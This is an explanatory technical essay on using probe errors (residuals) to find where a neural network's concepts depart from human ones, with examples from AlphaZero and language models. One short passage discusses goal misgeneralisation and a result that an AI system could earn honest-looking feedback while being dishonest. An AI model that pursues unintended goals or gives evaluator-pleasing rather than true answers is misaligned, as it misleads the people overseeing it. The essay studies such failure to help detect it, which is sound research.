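# Probe residuals as a tool for finding where a model's concept departs from ours

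## What a probe's errors can say about a model's concept

A probe is a simple predictor that researchers train to detect a human concept, such as "this photograph contains a dog" or "this statement is true", from the internal activity of a neural network. Researchers usually report how often a probe is right and take a high score as evidence that the network represents the concept. They pay less attention to its errors. Many errors are noise, but sometimes they cluster in one kind of input. A cluster can mean that the network's concept differs from ours for those inputs. Residual analysis is the attempt to find such differences from a probe's errors.

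### Activations, concepts, probes and residuals

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which we write as z(x) for an input x and a chosen layer. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied a chess-playing network in which each of 20 layers produces 16,384 numbers for every position.

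Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets aside the philosophical question of what a concept is and describes the roles that concepts play: a concept applies to some things and not to others, and whoever has learned it can carry out certain tasks. Work with probes needs only a simpler definition from McGrath and colleagues, in which a concept is a function c(x) that assigns a value to every input x. For "dog", c(x) is 1 if the photograph shows a dog and 0 if it does not; for "number of dogs", it can be 0, 1, 2 and so on. A labelling rule, which may be a computer program or a page of instructions for the people who label the photographs, defines the human version of the function. The model's version has no such rule, so researchers have to infer it.

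Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the standard account of how a probe works. The researcher takes a trained network, leaves it as it is, runs it on labelled inputs and records the activations. A second predictor, g, then learns to map the activations to the labels. Usually g is linear, which means that it multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. For labels on a continuous scale:

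g(z) = w · z + b

Here w holds one weight for each activation and b is a constant. For yes/no labels, a further function σ turns the same sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

g(z) = σ(w · z + b), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The residual is the label minus the probe's prediction, for one input that the probe did not see in training:

r(x) = c(x) − g(z(x))

If a photograph shows three dogs and the probe predicts 2.2, the residual is 0.8. With yes/no labels, we can coarsely record whether the probe lands on the wrong side of a threshold, usually 0.5, or more finely record the label minus the predicted probability. On the finer measure, a dog given a probability of 0.1 has a residual of 0.9, and a cat given 0.8 has a residual of −0.8. Positive residuals above the threshold are missed dogs, negative ones are false alarms, and larger residuals of either sign are more confident mistakes. Residuals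 on the training inputs are much less useful, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit chance patterns in that data.

### The label, the reading and the model's own computation

For every input, three values can differ. There is the human label c(x), there is the probe's reading g(z(x)), and there is whatever value the model itself computes and uses on the way to its output. Call this last one m(x). Nobody observes m(x) directly, but writing it down makes plain what a residual contains:

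c(x) − g(z(x)) = [c(x) − m(x)] + [m(x) − g(z(x))]

The first bracket is the gap between people and the model. If it is large on some identifiable set of inputs, there is a concept mismatch, which the method is meant to find. The second bracket is the gap between the model and the probe. The residual gives only the sum of the two gaps, so a large residual can come entirely from a poor probe, and a residual of zero can occur despite a serious mismatch if the gaps cancel.

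Cancelling is not unusual, because a probe trained on human labels will pick out the human concept wherever the activations carry it, whether or not the model uses it. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, used a driving simulator to make sets of street scenes that were identical except for one concept, such as whether a pedestrian was present. They trained linear probes on the activations of several small models that answer questions about images, and compared the probes with the models' answers. In some cases the probe separated the scenes well but the model still answered wrongly. They call this a "cognitive failure", and reserve "perceptual failure" for cases where a linear probe cannot find the information.

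*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction in general terms, separating the claim that a network's activations come to carry a concept from the claim that its later layers use it. Probes give evidence about whether the activations carry the concept, but testing whether later layers use it requires an intervention, in which the researcher deliberately changes the activations and watches the output. Belinkov describes one such experiment on language models, where removing grammatical properties that probes could read very well did not necessarily make the models' predictions much worse.

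### Forty errors in the snow

Suppose a "dog" probe makes 50 errors on 1,000 held-out photographs, giving it an accuracy of 95%. Forty of those errors are on the 60 photographs taken in snow.

| | Photographs | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In snow | 60 | 40 | 66.7% |
| Elsewhere | 940 | 10 | 1.1% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% |

The 60 photographs are an error slice, meaning a group of inputs that share a describable property and have an unusually high error rate. If the 50 errors had fallen at random, about three of them would have been in snow. A second probe with three errors in snow and 47 elsewhere would also score 95%, with a 5% error rate in both places. Overall accuracy therefore doesn't show that the first probe is nearly perfect on photographs without snow and much worse on those with it.

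The average also depends on the share of winter scenes in the test set. If they made up half the photographs and the two error rates stayed the same, the first probe would be wrong about 34% of the time.

Even so, probing studies often report only accuracy. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) criticizes most of them for this, though it focuses on the probe weights they discard rather than on the errors.

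McGrath and colleagues give three reasons why a probe's errors might be uninformative: the errors could be noise, the activations might lack the relevant information, or the restrictions they put on the probe might limit its accuracy. They think one of these is very likely for simple, objective concepts. For concepts that are complex or partly a matter of judgement, they think the errors could also reflect a "difference of opinion" between the network and the source of the labels. In that case the badly predicted inputs should have something in common, and in their chess network the inputs with the worst errors did.

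### Misgeneralised and alien concepts

One way a model's concept can depart from ours is by misgeneralising, so that it agrees with ours on the training data but differs elsewhere. For example, a child who learns the word "grandmother" from picture books might think it means a woman with grey hair. This works for every case in the books, but at the school gate the child calls a grey-haired teacher a grandmother and doesn't recognise a dark-haired grandmother as one.

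*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general form. Two settings of a network's parameters give functions that both score well on the training data but differ on the test data. Because the training score doesn't distinguish them, which one the network learns depends on the architecture's inductive biases and on chance, such as the random starting values.

The concept "true" is an important case for AI safety. During training, it may coincide with "what a human evaluator would accept as true". *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) proves that no training strategy that relies on feedback and depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback contains no mistakes. An agent that gives the answers people would judge to be true can earn the same feedback as an honest one. The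 theorem does not rule out methods that look at activations, such as probes, because it covers only strategies that depend on behaviour alone.

Goal misgeneralisation is the corresponding failure in an agent's goals. In a new situation, the agent stays competent but pursues a goal other than the intended one. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

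An alien concept is a model's concept that no existing human concept, or short combination of them, describes well. For example, a dog on a walk stops at some lampposts and passes others because of differences in smell that its owner has no word for and couldn't describe in a sentence or two. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines alien concepts as machine concepts that are effectively untranslatable into human terms, and holds that interpretability rests on the conjecture that few or none of them are vital to what a model does.

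Freiesleben speculates that there are probably many more concepts useful for pure prediction that people do not use than ones that they do. This is compatible with the conjecture, because a concept that people do not use may still be translatable into terms they understand. Freiesleben's example is the texture typical of sweaters, which a network might use to tell sweaters from shoes. People do not recognise sweaters that way, but the phrase "texture typical of sweaters" conveys roughly what the network would be using. An unfamiliar concept is alien only if attempts to translate it fail, and how often that happens is an open question.

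Concepts can also differ in ordinary ways. Lee and colleagues describe OthelloGPT, a network trained on move records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black stone" against "white stone" reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers instead used "my stone" against "your stone", from the point of view of the player to move, a probe at the fourth of seven layers reached 99%. Both distinctions are familiar to humans, but the second suited the network better. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) warns against giving a machine concept a familiar name when it merely overlaps with the human one, a mistake that a label like "dog probe" invites.

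### Six explanations of a residual

When a probe and a label disagree, there are six explanations to consider:

1. The label is wrong, or people dispute it.
2. The input or the layer lacks the information.
3. The probe is too weak to read what is there.
4. The probe reads a confounder, a property that went along with the concept in its training data.
5. The model has a different concept.
6. The model encodes our concept but acts on something else.

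Only the last two are findings about the model's concepts or aims. The others concern the data or the measuring instrument, and the procedure is meant to separate the two groups.

All six could produce the cluster in the snow. The labellers may have mistaken wolves for huskies, or disagreed about animals that are part wolf. White dogs on white ground may be invisible in overexposed photographs, and no probe can predict better than the full input allows, a limit that Garg (2026) calls the ceiling in *How High Is 0.6?*. The choice of layer also matters, because a network may not yet have computed a concept at an early layer and may no longer carry it in readable form at a late one.

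When a linear probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that the probe cannot use, because some concepts do not lie along a straight line in the activations. Lee and colleagues list several, including the days of the week, which some language models represent as a circle.

Confounders are probably the most likely source of false discoveries, because they produce the same tidy, describable clusters of errors that a mismatch would produce. If the dogs in the probe's training photographs mostly stood on grass, the probe may have learned to detect grass, in which case it will miss dogs in snow even if the network recognises them well. *Probing the Probes* (2025) examined images that a "dog" probe wrongly accepted and found signs that the probe was responding to features of living animals in general. Test photographs in which animal and background vary independently can show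 whether a probe relies on the background.

Even if the labels, photographs and probe are all sound, the network may treat snow as evidence against "dog", in which case its concept differs from ours. Freiesleben cites a well-known example in which a classifier may learn to tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Alternatively, the activations may distinguish dogs from wolves with or without snow, while the network's output follows the snow. If the probe picks up only the distinction between dogs and wolves, it agrees with the labels and leaves no residual, even when the model's answers are wrong. A residual appears when species and snow were so closely correlated in the probe's training data that its weights ended up on a mixture of both.

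Raynal, Slangen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations*, describe a similar thought experiment in which a classifier is 95% accurate but its errors recur in one small subgroup, even after retraining. They stress that a pattern in the residuals does not yet show a fault in what the model has learned. In a companion case, the error rate climbs steadily after someone replaces a sensor. The model seems to be failing, but the pattern disappears after recalibration. They advise keeping every explanation that fits the evidence and choosing a next test for which those explanations predict different results. For the snow photographs, one quick test is to have two careful people relabel all 60, which would take an afternoon. If the 40 errors remain, bad labels did not cause them.

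## Setting up a probe whose errors can be interpreted

Relabelling the 60 snow photographs tests one explanation after the errors have appeared. Researchers can deal with several others through choices they make before looking at any errors. The order matters because anyone who has seen forty errors in the snow photographs can probably find a layer, a stronger probe or a stricter meaning of "dog" that makes them disappear, and just as easily find one that keeps them.

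### The labelling rule

A vague labelling rule makes residuals hard to interpret. A rule for "dog", for example, has to specify how to label part-wolves and a tail at the edge of the frame.

Some sentences are hard to label true or false. *Neither True nor False* (2026) tests language models on sentences like "the hearts were red", said of a card on which only some of the hearts are red. On one reading the sentence is neither true nor false, but a person who takes "the hearts" to mean "some of the hearts" will call it true. "All the hearts were red" is plainly false. If a researcher labels both sentences false and the model treats them differently, the residual may reflect the researcher's labeling rule more than the model.

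Fiction raises the same problem. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a statement that places Bikini Bottom, a cartoon city, in the Pacific Ocean, and others about invented cities such as Norminsk. The paper classifies both kinds as neither true nor false.

Such inputs cause trouble if the rule has only two labels. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) trained a probe on true and false statements and added a procedure meant to flag any statement the probe could not classify with confidence. On statements that were neither true nor false, the probe still confidently classified most as one or the other. If someone had been forced to label these statements true or false, the probe's answers would have looked like confident errors or confident successes, depending on the labels they picked.

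A third label, "neither", also changes the probe. A mean-difference probe averages the activations for true statements and for false ones, then uses the direction from one average to the other. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which this kind of probe became unstable when the averages included "neither" examples, so it is best to decide before training whether to exclude those examples or give them their own class.

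### Layer and token

A language model computes separate activations for every token (a word or part of a word) at every layer, and most probes use activations from just one layer. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) sorts the usual token choices into fixed positions, such as the last token of the input; positions tied to the content, such as the last token of a name; and averages or maxima of the activations over many positions.

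Researchers often train probes on the last token's activations because the model has by then processed everything before it. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that the last token is sensitive to noise at the end of a text, and that averaging activations across tokens tends to do even worse because early tokens cannot carry information about later ones. Earlier researchers got their best results from the token where the model states its exact answer, but finding that token requires knowing the right answer.

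The way a probe is set up can by itself create a pattern in its errors. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained last-token probes on 113 yes/no tasks, including one to tell human writing from ChatGPT's. In that dataset, ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space. A probe that read only the final punctuation would do fairly well, and its errors would be the human texts that ended in a full stop.

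Researchers usually choose a layer by training a probe at each one and comparing the probes on validation data, which is separate from the training and test data. The comparison often uses AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) chose the layer with the highest AUROC on validation questions from one trivia dataset and kept it for every test set. Picking a new layer for each test set would let a researcher also pick which errors the probe makes.

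### Predictions on unseen inputs

Residuals should be computed on held-out inputs, and cross-validation makes this possible without giving up much training data. The researcher splits the inputs into, say, five parts, trains a probe on four, uses it to predict the labels in the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been held out once. Every input then has an out-of-sample residual, though the residuals come from five slightly different probes.

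Choosing the layer or the probe's settings also requires separate data. Garg uses different rows for training, selection and evaluation. Related inputs should stay in the same part of the split. If the same husky appears in ten photographs, all ten should be in one part, because otherwise the probe can recognise the animal. For the same reason, all locations from one complex are on the same side of the split in the New York City data that Garg re-analyses.

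The split between training and test examples needs to be recorded. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports results for one probe whose training examples and split nobody had recorded, so nobody can now separate its errors on inputs it was trained on from its errors on new ones.

### The probe's capacity

A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron, can combine activations in more complicated ways than a linear probe. This helps where a linear probe is too weak, but a powerful probe can learn to compute the human concept from other information in the activations, which removes the errors that would have revealed a mismatch. This problem is less obvious than a probe being too weak, and perhaps worse for residual analysis.

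A large probe can also learn the labellers' mistakes. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) found that larger image classifiers reproduced systematic label errors more closely than smaller ones did. The paper studied full classifiers, but a large probe trained on flawed labels could plausibly do the same, and the wrong labels would then leave no residual.

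For these reasons, a linear probe is a sensible default. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) gives another reason to use one. If a linear probe succeeds, a flat boundary must separate the two classes in the activations, so we learn something definite about the network.

Sparse probes restrict the input instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once and many of which people can describe. Kantamneni and colleagues trained a linear probe on only the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes, and found no consistent gain in accuracy over ordinary probes. They also found that one feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, which fell to 0.64 when they translated the sentences into French, because the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all.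 The choice of feature would therefore have produced a clear cluster of French sentences in that probe's residuals.

Some information seems to need a nonlinear probe. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) looked for the answers to simple tasks in the activations of six language models. One task was to give a word's first letter. On this task, in one model, the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to earlier layers, had the right answer among its top ten guesses 8% of the time. A nonlinear probe reached 91%. The logit lens is not trained, so the gap does not prove that a trained linear probe would have failed.

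A reasonable compromise is to run a linear and a nonlinear probe on identical splits, as *Generalizable Probes* did, and to treat the linear one as the main instrument. Errors that only the linear probe makes may be due to how the network stores the concept. That inference holds only if the nonlinear probe has not simply learned the task itself, which control tasks can test.

### Random labels and untrained networks

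Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. Knowing grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to memorise each word's label. Selectivity is their term for accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

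| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes have nearly the same accuracy on the real task, but the large nonlinear one can memorise almost anything, so its 97.3% accuracy and its few errors are weak evidence about ELMo.

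Selectivity can also affect which layer to probe. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer. If so, a first-layer probe can often succeed by recognising the word, and its errors will tend to fall on words in unusual roles, regardless of how the network represents them.

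In Nadaf's experiments, the shuffled-label control prevented six false discoveries. The nonlinear probe seemed to find the colours of objects in all six models, with the right colour among its top ten guesses 82–88% of the time. But it scored 88–99% on shuffled labels, because ten guesses cover most of the common colour words, whatever the object.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the ideal solution to Hewitt and Liang's control task is a lookup table, and that the task removes ambiguity, since a word like "love" can no longer be both a noun and a verb. One remedy, used in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), is to let no word sequence appear in both training and test data, so that memorising does not help. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), control accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers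 replaced the trained network with a random one. The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as on the probe, and it is safest for comparing probes on the same activations.

A single shuffle can give a misleading control score by chance. *Refit the Probe* (2026) repeated the control with ten shuffles on each of three trained models. On a task where guessing gives 50%, the average control scores stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes were almost perfect.

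The other standard control is a network with the same architecture and random weights. It has learned nothing, but its activations still carry a good deal of information about the input, and Garg notes that probes on random networks can be quite accurate. If a dog probe on an untrained network makes the same forty errors on snow photographs, the photographs or the probe probably caused them, rather than anything the trained network learned.

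### Floor, ceiling and headroom

None of these controls measures how much of a concept anyone could read directly from the input. Garg's method does, using two reference points on the same scale as the probe's score. For numerical targets, that scale is R², the share of variance explained, which is 0 for a predictor that always guesses the average and 1 for a perfect one.

Let T be the target, I the full input, and O some simple part or description of the input that the researcher declares in advance. Then:

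floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Here Var(T) is the variance of the target, and E[Var(T | O)] is the average variance that remains once O is known. The floor is thus the best R² that anyone could get from the simple information, and the ceiling the best from the whole input. The gap between them is the headroom. Garg's normalised score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

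normalised score = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A score of 0 means the probe does no better than the simple information, and a negative score means it does worse. Activations are computed from the input, so no probe on them can beat the true ceiling. Researchers often have to estimate the zero point and the ceiling by training predictors on O and on I, and underestimating either one makes the probe look better than it is.

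Garg's clearest example is a small network that learned to do meta-analysis, combining the results of several studies into one estimate. For each study, the network receives the result and its sampling variance σ², which measures the study's noise. It does not receive τ², which measures how much the true effects differ between studies. The correct weight for a study is 1/(σ² + τ²), so the network has to infer τ² from how scattered the results are. The probe's target is the logarithm of the sum of the weights.

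The sampling variances alone explain 1% of the variation in this target. With the results added, the best possible predictor explains 82%. The probe on the largest network explains 64%:

(0.64 − 0.01) / (0.82 − 0.01) = 0.63 / 0.81 ≈ 0.78

So the probe recovers 78% of the variance that any predictor could explain. The ceiling is just as useful for interpreting residuals. The probe leaves 36% of the total variance unexplained, but no predictor could explain half of that (18% of the total), so half of the probe's squared error gives no information about the network.

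### When the data lose information

Garg then tested the same networks on noisier studies, in which sampling variance made up most of the uncertainty. For the largest network:

| | Floor | Ceiling | Probe | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Noisier data | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

On unfamiliar data, the probe recovered about the same share of the headroom between floor and ceiling, even though the raw score fell by more than a third and the network's squared prediction error rose twelvefold. Those two figures alone would suggest that the network's representation broke down, but the ceiling had also dropped, because noisier results reveal less about τ². Subtracting the floor does not correct for a lower ceiling. In a version with linear predictors throughout, the gain over the floor fell from 0.58 to 0.31, while the headroom fell in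 nearly the same proportion, from 0.62 to 0.33.

Even so, the network's final estimates had about twice the error of an ideal method that knows τ², compared with 1.03 times on the original data. Some of that gap is unavoidable because the network has to infer τ², and the rest may come from how it uses the information.

An error slice can form in the same way. If the snow photographs are overexposed, their ceiling is lower, and even a probe that read the network perfectly would make more errors on them. Researchers should therefore estimate the floor and ceiling for each suspicious group as well as for the whole test set. Nobody can calculate the ceiling for photographs exactly, but people's accuracy on the same images, viewed at the network's input resolution, gives a rough estimate.

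### Place names and user attributes

Garg also applied the method to published probes on language models, including Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probes, which read the coordinates of places and the dates of people and works from Llama-2's activations for their names. Garg's floor uses only the short letter sequences in each name, with no language model.

| Target | Floor | Probe, 7B model | Probe, 70B model |
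|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures (dates) | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Entertainment (dates) | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

Spelling is a surprisingly good guide to where in the world a place is, but the probes do much better. Garg cannot estimate the ceiling here and sets it to 1, which can only understate a positive score. Even so, the probes recover 70% and 77% of the headroom. For New York City, the smaller model's score is below the floor, and the larger model's is within the floor's 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37. Many of the names contain a borough or a number, so if the probe puts a Queens playground in Brooklyn, the error may come from the wording of the name rather than from a distorted map of the city in the model.

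A raw score is hard to interpret on its own. For the smaller model, the probes for both sets of dates score 0.79, but the normalised score is 0.46 for historical figures and 0.75 for entertainment.

Another set of published probes predicts a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat's activations during a conversation, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. Garg uses accuracy instead of R² because these targets are categories. A simple classifier given only the words and letter sequences of the conversation reaches 0.92 to 0.98, and the difference is within the margin of error for every probe. Because the classifier leaves so little room for improvement, the normalised score varies widely, from −0.24 for education to 0.27 for gender, and Garg advises comparing the raw figures instead. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat wrote the conversations while playing users with a given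 attribute, so the text contained clues by design. These accuracies therefore don't show whether the model forms a representation of its user.

Simple baselines also outperform probes in other settings. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes*, a length-based rule beat both probes tested against it in all 20 runs.

### Wrong labels

Even with a clear rule, some labels will be wrong. Northcutt and colleagues used out-of-sample predictions to flag suspicious labels in the test sets of ten widely used datasets. Five paid workers then checked each flagged example, or each of a sample of the flagged examples when there were too many. The workers confirmed 51% of the flags on average, and the estimated error rate across the ten test sets averaged at least 3.3%. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) estimates that at least 27.3% of the labels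 in one medical test set are probably wrong.

A label error rate of a few per cent is large compared with a good probe's error rate. If a probe disagrees with 5% of the labels and 3.3% of the labels are wrong, the wrong labels could account for two thirds of the disagreements.

Probe errors can expose bad labels. Kantamneni and colleagues studied CoLA, a dataset of English sentences labelled by people as grammatical or ungrammatical. One sparse-autoencoder feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences it flagged despite a "grammatical" label did look ungrammatical. Three language models then judged 1,000 random sentences, and their majority verdict contradicted the label for 25% of them. Native speakers consulted by the dataset's creators had disagreed with the labels 13% of the time, so some of the 25% may be the language models' own mistakes.

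The researchers first credited the sparse autoencoder with the discovery, but later found that logistic regression, a linear probe, picked out such sentences too. But the single feature did best on the sentences with apparently wrong labels, followed by the 128-feature probe, with logistic regression well behind. This would make sense if probes with more freedom to fit the labels also learn more of the labeling mistakes.

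Checking only the errors gives a skewed picture. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed 31 apparent mistakes by GPT-4o and blamed the annotators for 13 of them. It did not check the cases where the model and annotators agreed, so it could only guess that few of those labels were wrong. The study looked at the model's answers, not a probe's readings, but the same problem applies to probes. A fair check relabels a random sample of agreements along with the errors. It also hides the predictions from the people relabelling, as *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) did when correcting two logic datasets.

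### Disputed labels

Sometimes a wrong label has no correct replacement. Northcutt and colleagues confirmed 2,916 label errors in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but most workers agreed on the suggested replacement for only about half of them. For the rest, the workers saw both the originally labeled object and the suggested one, saw neither, or could not agree.

To measure disagreement, several people label each input independently. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) treats each label as a draw with probability p of being positive, which has variance p(1 − p). If seven out of ten people call an animal a dog, p is about 0.7 and the variance about 0.21. When the test label c comes from one randomly chosen person and the probe predicts g, the expected squared residual is:

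E[(c − g)²] = p(1 − p) + (p − g)²

Human disagreement would contribute to the squared residuals even if the probe matched human opinion perfectly. Only error beyond that amount can be evidence that the model's concept differs from ours. Suppose 70% of people would apply a label to an example. A probe that correctly predicts 0.7 has an expected squared residual of 0.21, and it will be on the wrong side of the threshold for 30% of such labels. A probe that predicts 0.1 has an expected squared residual of 0.21 + (0.7 − 0.1)² = 0.57, and the extra 0.36 needs an explanation.

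With five annotators, the estimate for any one photograph is rough, so it is better to average over a whole slice. The observed variance is also slightly too small. If there are n annotators, multiplying it by n/(n − 1) corrects this.

In the snow example, the probe was wrong on 40 of 60 photographs. If people had been evenly split on all 60, a probe that matched human opinion would have made about 30 errors, and would have made 40 or more less than 1% of the time. Ordinary disagreement is therefore unlikely to explain the errors, but a single labeller who always mistakes huskies for wolves still could.

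Systematic disagreement of this kind is more dangerous than random disagreement because a shared misunderstanding concentrates errors in one describable group, just as a concept mismatch would. Random label swaps scatter errors over the whole test set. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), researchers randomly swapped 37% of the labels for two types of mistake by medical language models, to match the rate at which annotators disagreed. Accuracy fell only from 66.3% to 60.7%, but they warn that real disagreement may be less random.

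It helps to know why annotators disagree. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) uses a further reviewer to determine whether an annotator overlooked something, entered the wrong value or holds a different view. In the first two cases, the label needs correcting. A real difference of view may mean that the labelling rule covers two concepts, which the researcher can probe separately. The model's uncertainty can't replace asking people, because *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) finds that it only partly matches human disagreement.

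### What to fix in writing before looking at errors

- The labelling rule, with decisions on borderline cases and on inputs that are neither one thing nor the other.
- The layer and token, and the validation data that will decide between candidates.
- The main probe, and a second one of different capacity for comparison.
- The split, including which related inputs have to stay together.
- The random-label and untrained-network controls, and the result that would disqualify the probe.
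- The simple information that defines the floor, and how to estimate the ceiling.
- The number of annotators per input, and the level of disagreement at which a group of errors no longer counts as evidence.
- Who will relabel the errors and a random sample of agreements, without seeing the probe's predictions.

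## Reading the largest errors, with a chess network as the example

Once a researcher has fixed the label, layer, probe and split, the simplest way to use the errors is to list the largest ones and look at them. McGrath and colleagues did this in 2021 with DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero. Their analysis fills about a page of a long paper and uses roughly fifteen positions. It is still one of the clearest examples of the method, and it is small enough for a reader to check how much the evidence supports.

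### Two chess engines

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move and a value v, which estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues trained the network entirely on games AlphaZero played against itself, adjusting v towards the result of each game. During play, the search explores possible continuations, and the network supplies a value at the end of each line.

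Stockfish 8, AlphaZero's opponent in test matches, has an older design. Its programmers wrote a list of features φ(s), such as material, pawn structure and king safety, and the evaluation of a position s is a weighted sum of them:

score(s) = w · φ(s)

Silver and colleagues note that this sum is considered accurate only for "quiet" positions, where no captures or checks are pending. If Black has just taken a knight and White can take back, the sum still counts White as a knight down. Stockfish avoids this problem with a quiescence search, which plays out the captures before applying the evaluation. Stockfish also searched about 70 million positions a second, while AlphaZero searched 80,000 and depended much more on its network to choose promising lines.

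### A probe for Stockfish's score

McGrath and colleagues probed for Stockfish 8's total score, which is the weighted sum alone, without any search. The score is partly a matter of judgement, and they thought that probe errors on such concepts could be informative. They admit that the choice is arbitrary, since engines differ and no grandmaster's assessment is the same as Stockfish's. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), Stockfish 12 was the first version to include a neural network in its evaluation, so using that version would also have changed the labels.

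The positions came from 100,000 randomly chosen games in ChessBase, an archive of human chess. After removing duplicates, the researchers sampled 100,000 positions for training, 30,000 for validation and 30,000 for testing. They split the data by position rather than by game, so a test position could have a neighbour from the same game in the training set. That would tend to make the test errors smaller, so it is unlikely to have produced the outliers.

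The probe was linear, with a penalty on the size of its weights. Training minimised

mean squared error + λ · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |b|)

The penalty makes the probe sparse by pushing most of the 16,384 weights to zero. The researchers chose λ on the validation data. For the error analysis, they used the activations after block 10 of 20 in the fully trained network, where the probe was most accurate, with an R² above 0.75. The same kind of probe did very badly on the network early in training, so the architecture alone does not explain the high score.

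### Twelve positions with a queen to take

For each test position, McGrath and colleagues squared the residual:

ε(x) = (c(x) − g(z(x)))²

They then looked at the positions above the 99.95th percentile, about 15 of the 30,000. In 12 of them, the probe's score was better for White than Stockfish's. In all 12, White could take Black's queen and Stockfish's score was below zero. The paper does not describe what the other three or so had in common.

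"White" here most likely means the player to move, because AlphaZero's input always shows the board from that player's side. This matters because the player to move can usually move their own queen out of attack, but can take an attacked enemy queen at once.

For example, suppose Black's queen has just captured White's queen, and White can recapture. A queen is usually counted as nine pawns, so adding up the pieces on the board puts White at about −9. Once White recaptures, material is level. If the probe predicts −2, the residual is −9 − (−2) = −7. Its square is 49, compared with 0.25 for an error of half a pawn.

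The two versions of the paper describe the positions slightly differently. In the 2021 version, White can often take the queen without an exchange, and the disagreement is greatest halfway through a trade of queens. In the 2022 journal version, McGrath and colleagues write that White can recapture the queen as part of an exchange.

### Why the scores might differ

McGrath and colleagues attribute the errors to how the engines search, an explanation they call a hypothesis in the journal version. Stockfish extends its search while an exchange is under way, so its evaluation function never has to allow for the recapture. AlphaZero's search, as they describe it, runs to a fixed depth and may stop in the middle of an exchange. The network must then do some of the looking ahead itself, and the probe detects the result.

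The fixed depth is probably not essential to the argument. Silver and colleagues describe lines that run from the current position to a leaf of the search tree, without mentioning a fixed depth, but those lines can also end in the middle of an exchange. AlphaZero's training target gives a simpler reason for the same difference. The network learns to predict who will win, and a player about to recapture a queen is not really a queen behind, so the network has to account for the recapture however deep the search goes.

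Other probes in the study fit this account. One detected with high accuracy whether the opponent could give checkmate in one move if the turn passed to them, which requires looking a move ahead. Another detected whether the player to move could capture the opponent's queen. Probes for the difference in piece counts did best at an early layer of the trained network and much worse at later ones. The network may use this difference to compute something else and then stop representing it in a form a linear probe can read.

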